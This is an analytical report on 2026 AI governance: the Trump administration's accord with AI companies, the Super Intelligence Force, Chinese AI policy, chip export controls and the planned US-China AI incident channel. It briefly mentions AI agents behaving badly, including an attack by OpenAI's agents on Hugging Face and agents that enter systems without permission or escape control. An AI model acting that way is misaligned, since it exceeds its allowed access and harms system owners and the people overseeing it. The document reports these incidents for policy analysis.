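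In October, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reported that Jay Clayton, by then in charge of Trump's AI task force, might still permit industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation. Clayton knows the model well from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the brokerage industry's self-regulator.

### September and the accord

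Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on 12 September for the industry to slow down, preferably through regulation. Two days later Trump said that the only AI regulation the country needed was a "strong and smart president". He wrote on social media that whoever wins AI wins, and that there was a conspiracy against AI and data centres that pleased only China. Hours later he phoned in to an event held by the podcast that Sacks co-hosts and promised that robots would not take over, while Huang, on stage, held his phone to the microphone.

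Vance was also suspicious because he found it odd that so many AI companies were begging for regulation, and he compared their requests to a Trojan horse. By 25 September, Trump was calling for AI to stay "exactly where it is", and Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, judged that even Xi Jinping's position contrasted with Trump's.

Trump had dinner with Amodei on Sunday 27 September. Two days later he hosted the leaders of the main AI companies and announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. He called it morally binding, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). The companies promised internal controls to monitor what their AI can do, teams to run those controls, outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams.

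Trump said there was "a lot of commonality in the room". Pfeiffer and Huo, in *Trump hosts tech executives as administration doubles down on AI*, pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a coordinated slowdown, while Nvidia and Meta opposed one. They could all sign the accord because it covers how each company supervises its own work, not how fast any of them should go. It also doesn't create the shared regulator that Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk had objected to. For Bessent and Wiles, the accord was probably better than nothing, since the companies promised to work with outside auditors.

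In December the task force and the companies agreed that each company should hire an auditor by the end of the year and have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. Each company will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet by then to review compliance, CNA reported. The companies will therefore be setting their own standards just before the government decides what its role should be.

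### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump assigned the Super Intelligence Force to work out that role. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, it has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should do. Counting from the announcement, the deadline is 1 February. The force had started work by mid-October, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

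None of the four leaders Trump named had been prominent in the fight over the orders. Clayton is a corporate lawyer and former prosecutor. Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office, was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Emil Michael of the Pentagon was an executive at Uber, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. The fourth, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission. Trump may have chosen them to avoid the quarrel between Bessent, Lutnick and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Wiles, who had wanted more scrutiny, kept her influence because the force reports to both her and Trump. But Cairncross, one of her main allies, left the government in November.

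Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high", which sounds like something Sacks would say. But his force has been firmer with companies than Sacks would probably have liked, demanding that they report incidents at once. STL.News reported that it is also looking at how the government could respond better under existing authorities. Relying on those authorities limits what the force can achieve quickly. It could recommend a licensing law, but until Congress passed one, the administration would depend on persuasion and on powers like those Lutnick used in June.

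The Justice Department set up its own task force, which will be the main point of contact with Clayton's. The department's task force will target foreign states, criminals, and individuals or companies that misuse AI or commit fraud, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. It will also advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". Trump's officials have been more willing to pursue people who misuse AI than to restrict the companies that build it. The June order likewise told prosecutors to prioritize hackers who use AI.

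### What moved the decisions

Officials acted quickly on new evidence when they could do so on their own authority. Lutnick's department banned foreigners from Fable 5 three days after its release. New evidence had much less effect on decisions that needed Trump's signature. His staff wrote an order in response to Mythos, but he cancelled it. The attack on Hugging Face led to months of meetings but no new order by mid-September. Trump's aides had little success convincing him that AI has significant downsides, according to people who spoke to the Journal. A scenario in which one frightening briefing changes government policy therefore needs to specify who is frightened and what that person can do without the president's approval.

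Access to Trump mattered, but nearly everyone in the dispute had it. Wiles runs his staff, and Amodei had dinner with him. Sacks, Huang and Zuckerberg had the advantage of telling Trump what he already believed. Axios reported that he hadn't been keen on the May draft himself. They also had the easier task, because opponents of a regulator only had to raise enough doubt for Trump to leave things as they were, while its supporters needed the companies, several departments and the president to agree on a design. Officials complained to executives that they couldn't build a consensus while the industry was divided and chief executives kept contacting the president directly. In *AI 2027*, a president also defers to advisers from the technology industry, but one company dominates in that scenario. In 2026 rival companies lobbied against each other, which made inaction even more likely.

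China was the reason Trump gave most often. It fits his general preference for speed, but it doesn't explain every decision. Officials who wanted to stay ahead of China could favour fewer rules, to let American companies move faster, or tighter control, to keep the technology from foreigners. Trump used the argument for fewer rules against the May draft. Three weeks later, his commerce secretary acted on something like the argument for tighter control, which took an American company's best models off the market.

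Markets probably had a general influence. The AI boom had lifted share prices, and Trump wanted more data centres partly to strengthen the economy. But the accounts of the May and August decisions mention no market movement that prompted them. Bessent, meanwhile, wanted more oversight because he was concerned about the financial system.

Public opinion changed the administration's language more clearly than its policy. Polls showed that most Americans opposed data centres in their communities, and outside advisers warned Trump that he could seem out of touch, but he kept defending data centres. He also decided that AI had a branding problem and renamed it. The accord and the new task force came within six weeks of the November elections, so he may have wanted to show that he was acting. However, Mint notes that he had promised a task force about a month before creating it, so the idea didn't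 come from the accord.

The election results came too late to explain most of this. The Justice Department announced its task force two days after the vote, but the memorandum behind it dates from 13 October. The Democrats also won too few seats to override a veto on their own. A provisional count by Novak, in *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*, gave them at least 54 seats in the Senate, with two undecided, and at least 252 in the House, with 25 undecided. An override takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, so they would need Republican votes even if they won every remaining race. They can still investigate, and Engadget, in *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), expects them to look into what the AI companies did over the past two years. Companies that have relied on phone calls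 to the president may have to explain those calls to a committee from January, a few weeks before Clayton's report is due.

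## The record in Beijing and between the two governments

Chinese companies are certainly competing hard in AI, but it is less clear that their government is trying to reach AGI before the United States does, because Beijing publishes a great deal about its AI plans and very little about how it arrived at them. American opponents of AI regulation usually assume that China is racing to build the most powerful systems and would use any American delay to get ahead.

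### Who decides in China

Xi Jinping, the Communist Party's general secretary, and a few other top party leaders set the direction for AI policy. A party commission for science and technology, created in 2023, coordinates the ministries. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues the plans. Under the State Council, the National Development and Reform Commission steers investment, the industry ministry deals with manufacturers and telecommunications networks, and the science ministry funds research. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) decides which AI services companies may offer to the public.

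All four agencies supported the Chinese delegation in AI talks with the Biden administration, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Foreign Ministry led the delegation when the two sides met in Geneva in May 2024.

Local governments compete for AI companies with subsidies, cheap electricity and data centres. In July 2025 Xi asked officials whether every province really had to go into AI, computing power and electric cars, which suggests that he doesn't fully control where the money goes. Companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot compete with each other for customers and researchers, much as American companies do.

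Chinese regulators can overrule what the country's AI companies want. In July 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a chip weak enough to meet earlier American limits. Chinese AI companies wanted it, but the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia to explain suspected security flaws, and news reports at the time said that officials were discouraging purchases. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter to April 2025, when Washington stopped the sales, but sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter to October, after sales were legal again. Slow American licensing was part of the reason, but Beijing was evidently willing to make its own companies do without the chip.

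Outsiders mostly learn about Beijing's choices from their effects. Even specialists in China can lack information. When the two governments agreed in May 2026 to resume AI talks, the AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai cited Reuters, a foreign news agency, when it reported that trade negotiators were coordinating the talks. In Washington, quarrels among Trump's advisers quickly reached the newspapers. Chinese officials presumably quarrel too, but they rarely tell reporters about it, so their government can look more united than it is.

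### Whether Beijing is pursuing AGI

CNAS offers four "lenses" for interpreting China's approach, which it describes as a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. It concludes that AGI is becoming a higher priority for the Chinese government but does not guide the country's AI community as it guides Silicon Valley, and might never do so.

Chinese documents on AI are hard to interpret partly because the usual Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many kinds of task. The Politburo, the party's senior leadership body, used the term in April 2023 when it called for attention to developing the technology, and it could have meant either. An American analyst who always translates the term as "AGI" will see evidence of a race to build AGI in documents that may only be about better chatbots.

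China's main AI plans are clearer about how widely AI should be used than about how powerful it should become. In 2017 the State Council set the goal of making China a leading world centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A country could meet those adoption targets with AI far short of AGI. But wide adoption would give Chinese companies revenue, data and customers that would help them build more advanced systems, so the plan doesn't rule out a more ambitious aim.

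Xi has called for both speed and caution. In April 2025 he told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks. He wanted China to become self-reliant in the technology and concentrate on applications, but also to build systems to monitor it, warn of dangers and respond to emergencies. In Shenzhen in November 2026 he told Trump that the two countries should coordinate against safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relays the official Xinhua account. Such statements are easy to make, but they do show that Xi is willing to publicly treat loss of control as a real problem.

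China's rules are better evidence, because they burden its companies. Since August 2023, a company has had to pass a security assessment before it offers the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The United States has no such requirement. But much of the assessment concerns forbidden political content, and the rule covers public services rather than laboratory research. The rule probably slows Chinese products more than it slows any attempt to build AGI.

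Publicly announced spending also falls well short of a crash programme. In January 2025 the state set up an AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion. A month later Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years. In RAND's "Two Moonshots", the party spends $200 billion on AGI in 12 months, which is 25 times the fund and about 11 times Alibaba's average annual commitment. The real totals have probably grown since, and these figures leave out local subsidies and the much larger state funds for chip-making.

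### The possibility of a hidden programme

Beijing's official silence about AGI proves little, because the United States also kept quiet about the Manhattan Project. Some Chinese companies are open about their ambitions. DeepSeek's founder has described AGI as his goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a starting point on the way to superintelligence. The state wouldn't need its own laboratory if it could give one of these companies more chips and secret instructions. *The Wall Street Journal* reported early in 2025 that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to visit the United States. A government that wanted to protect a strategic project would give that advice, but so would one that feared losing talented people or having them arrested.

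A large secret programme would also need chips and researchers, and China has too few advanced chips to hide a big diversion easily. If the state had taken a large share of them, Chinese companies' public models would probably have fallen further behind American ones. The gap was wide on some general measures in late 2026, but American chip controls could just as well be the cause.

It would be more telling if Chinese researchers stopped publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. Many Chinese laboratories still publish papers and model weights. A small secret team could work alongside them, but a national effort on the scale that "Two Moonshots" describes would need the people who write those papers.

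Rendall and colleagues are right to qualify their view of China with "yet". An open drive by companies, with growing state support, is more plausible than a hidden national project, and it could quickly become a state programme if Xi decided that AGI was close or that Washington was racing to get it first.

### Chip controls in practice

The United States first restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Each time, Nvidia designed a weaker chip that met the new limits. The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, allowed them again that summer, and in December said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. Its willingness to allow these sales for a share of the revenue suggests that the administration did not believe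 chips would decide a race to superintelligence.

In November 2026 the H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a licence, but Chinese companies had placed few orders. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they were trying to develop their own chips and were "probably many years behind", according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by AsiaOne. Beijing may have been steering companies towards Chinese suppliers, as it did with the H20. The companies may have distrusted a supply that Washington had already cut off once. They may also have had a better option, because they could rent more advanced American chips in data centres abroad.

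On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to close that route. *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, from the news aggregator HeadTopics, reports that exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States. The rule's success will depend partly on how carefully American cloud companies check who is renting from them.

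Even a complete ban on renting compute abroad would mainly delay Chinese laboratories. In an invented example, if a laboratory rented a third of its compute abroad and its supply at home grew by 50% a year, it would return to its original total one year after losing the rented third. That delay could matter a great deal if AGI were close, but much less if it were ten years away.

The new rule may also reveal Beijing's priorities. If Chinese companies ignored the H200 because they could rent better chips, their H200 orders should rise in 2027. If orders stay low, the government is probably accepting worse chips now to gain independence later. Leaders who expected AGI to decide the balance of power within a year or two would have little reason to do that.

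China has ways to retaliate. Its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, and the country dominates the supply of rare earths and several other minerals that American manufacturers need. An economist in *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* (The Straits Times) advised Beijing against using the rare-earth controls because that would wreck the trade truce. She also said Chinese officials realised that divisions inside the Trump administration were behind the latest curbs, which gave them a reason to stay close to Trump himself.

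### Claims of copying and theft

Export controls don't stop a company from learning from a rival's model over the internet. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models and to train their own models on the answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the charge and also favours strict chip controls. But it is well placed to see who is using its service, and distillation would help explain how laboratories with fewer chips stay within months of the leaders.

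If the distillation charge is true, it helps explain how China keeps up, but it is weaker evidence that China can overtake the United States. A laboratory that learns mainly from another model's answers will tend to stay behind that model, and it would need its own research and a lot of compute to move ahead. American officials who cite distillation as proof that China is about to win are therefore drawing the wrong conclusion.

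Stealing a model's weights would be a much bigger gain, but the best-documented theft so far was of trade secrets about Google's AI chips and supercomputers. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former engineer at the company of economic espionage and of stealing the secrets for the benefit of China. They would help China build the machines that train a model, whereas the theft in *AI 2027* gives it a finished model. A successful theft of weights might never become public, since the victim may not notice and neither government would gain much by announcing it.

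### The agreements of May and September

Trump and Xi put AI back on the agenda when they met in Beijing in mid-May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the visit as a set of deals for American workers, farmers and industry. Four days after the visit ended, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said the leaders had also agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals of any kind and described the strategic competition as unchanged.

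In 2026 both governments gave the AI talks to their trade negotiators. The National Security Council and the State Department had led the earlier round for the United States, and Geopolitechs thinks they saw it as a specialised channel for managing AI risks. China seemed to see it more as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, like past talks on climate change. Trade negotiators meet often, so AI gets a regular place on the agenda, but either side can now delay a discussion of rogue AI to get a concession on chips or soybeans. Fudan University expected the talks to lean towards trade matters such as export controls.

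China's Commerce Ministry said that the first AI dialogue under this arrangement took place at trade talks in the United States shortly before Xi's state visit, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*. During the visit, from 23 to 25 September, the leaders agreed to make the dialogue permanent and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists this agreement seventh of the eight.

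The White House text is almost identical, as a comparison in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows, but the governments disagree about what to call the technology. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence". China's Foreign Ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, and it has continued to write "AI".

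| | American account | Chinese account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Incident channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| Wider purpose | Managing specific dangers, such as rogue agents | A path to global governance, with the UN at the centre |

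The name could cause practical trouble, because a channel for "SI incidents" would exclude every incident so far if "super intelligence" had the meaning that researchers give it. Bessent clearly reads the term more broadly. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, he suggested that the talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

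The disagreement about purpose is more serious. China wants the UN to have a central role in governing AI. At the November Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The two governments can still warn each other about accidents, but they are unlikely to agree on who should write the rules.

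### What the incident channel would need

The players in RAND's rogue-AI exercise wanted a back channel to Beijing that would already be working when a crisis began. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Bessent said in a speech on 10 November 2026 that the two countries were still establishing a direct channel for prompt warnings about serious incidents. He also said he expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

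Neither government has explained which incidents would count, but specialists in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* made several suggestions. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an obvious trigger would be an AI agent that gets into websites or other online systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and said anything affecting the control of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly.

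If any of the affected systems had been in China, the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face would probably have required a message to Beijing under Triolo's threshold, but might not have under Chan's. A low threshold would produce many messages about minor events, but it would also give officials on both sides practice in judging whether to believe each other.

Triolo points out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The United States still has no federal law requiring this. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but an operator may not know that an AI was responsible.

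Open-weight models create a gap in warning between the two governments that neither can easily close. If a criminal in a third country runs a Chinese model on rented computers and the model attacks an American bank, the Chinese developer may know nothing about it. Beijing would then have no warning to send, and Washington might not believe that Beijing hadn't known.

A government that sends a warning may also have to reveal what an unreleased model can do or how it discovered the incident. Triolo thinks a channel could remain useful during periods of high tension, but that its survival would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. The military precedent is discouraging. Beijing suspended a hotline in August 2022 after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023, but they used it little, according to UA.News'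 *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Many scenarios combine an AI attack with a confrontation over Taiwan, and an AI channel that closes whenever the governments quarrel would be unavailable in those crises.

### What happened in November

Bessent said before leaving for China that the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Trump and Xi met there for about an hour on 19 November and discussed AI, but their officials probably did not hold a formal session of the dialogue. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* mentions none, and neither does the Xinhua account that Global Times relayed. The governments would probably have announced a session, since both had publicised similar meetings earlier in the month. The Pentagon announced that a working group on military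 crisis communication had met on 2 and 3 November, and China's Commerce Ministry announced the first meeting of a new Board of Trade on 13 November.

The Chinese account of the summit promised more cooperation on AI but gave no details. Bessent described the most specific result the next day, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how it would work.

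Xi had already agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put that in writing. The understanding Bessent described covers far more but is a much weaker commitment. Xi's published remark that AI should remain under human control is consistent with that understanding but does not confirm it.

The word "involved" would also need a definition. An officer who has ten minutes to approve 100 targets chosen by an AI is involved in every decision, but has only six seconds for each. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI so that they can make decisions faster than their adversaries. He worries that, without clear limits, commanders under pressure will come to rely on the machine's recommendations. An inspector would find it hard to check whether an officer was involved,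 because a system that waits for an officer's approval can look the same from outside as one that doesn't.

### Competing and talking at once

The new chip rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. China's foreign and commerce ministries had both objected to it, but Xi still welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power. Competition and talks have gone on together, at least in 2026. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship allows. He said China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept limits that would keep it in second place.

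The talks may also have restrained the competition a little. When reporters asked Trump about his advisers' divisions over China on 16 November, he said that he didn't want to insult the country just before his visit, and American media reported that he had put off tougher chip limits, according to HeadTopics. Although he says that whoever wins AI wins, he was also relaxed about selling China chips, the main ingredient of AI. He suggested that Nvidia might sell China its more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the best.

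Another scandal made chips more sensitive in Washington that month. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over allegations about his connection with a Chinese national accused of spying. Bessent said the leaders did not discuss it. Whether or not the allegations are true, the scandal will probably make it harder for American officials to argue for selling China more chips.

Americans also use China's progress in their domestic arguments. According to The Straits Times, Trump said in September that the United States would be in "a very bad position" if it didn't win. Mark Zuckerberg has called for policies that speed up American innovation and slow rivals, which would benefit Meta. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that staying ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, although he has also wanted more oversight of American models.

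In public, Chinese officials talk more about American obstruction than about American progress. Each new restriction supports the case for self-reliance that Xi made in 2025, and it helps Chinese chip-makers whose products would struggle to compete with Nvidia's. American controls may therefore slow China's AI companies while strengthening the people in China who want the country to build everything itself. Outsiders can't tell how much influence these people have on Xi, or whether anyone in Beijing uses America's advances to argue for a crash programme.

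Much of the present calm depends on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they were never going to have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge." They were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and the trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. The AI talks share negotiators with the trade talks, so a collapse of the truce could end both sets of talks.
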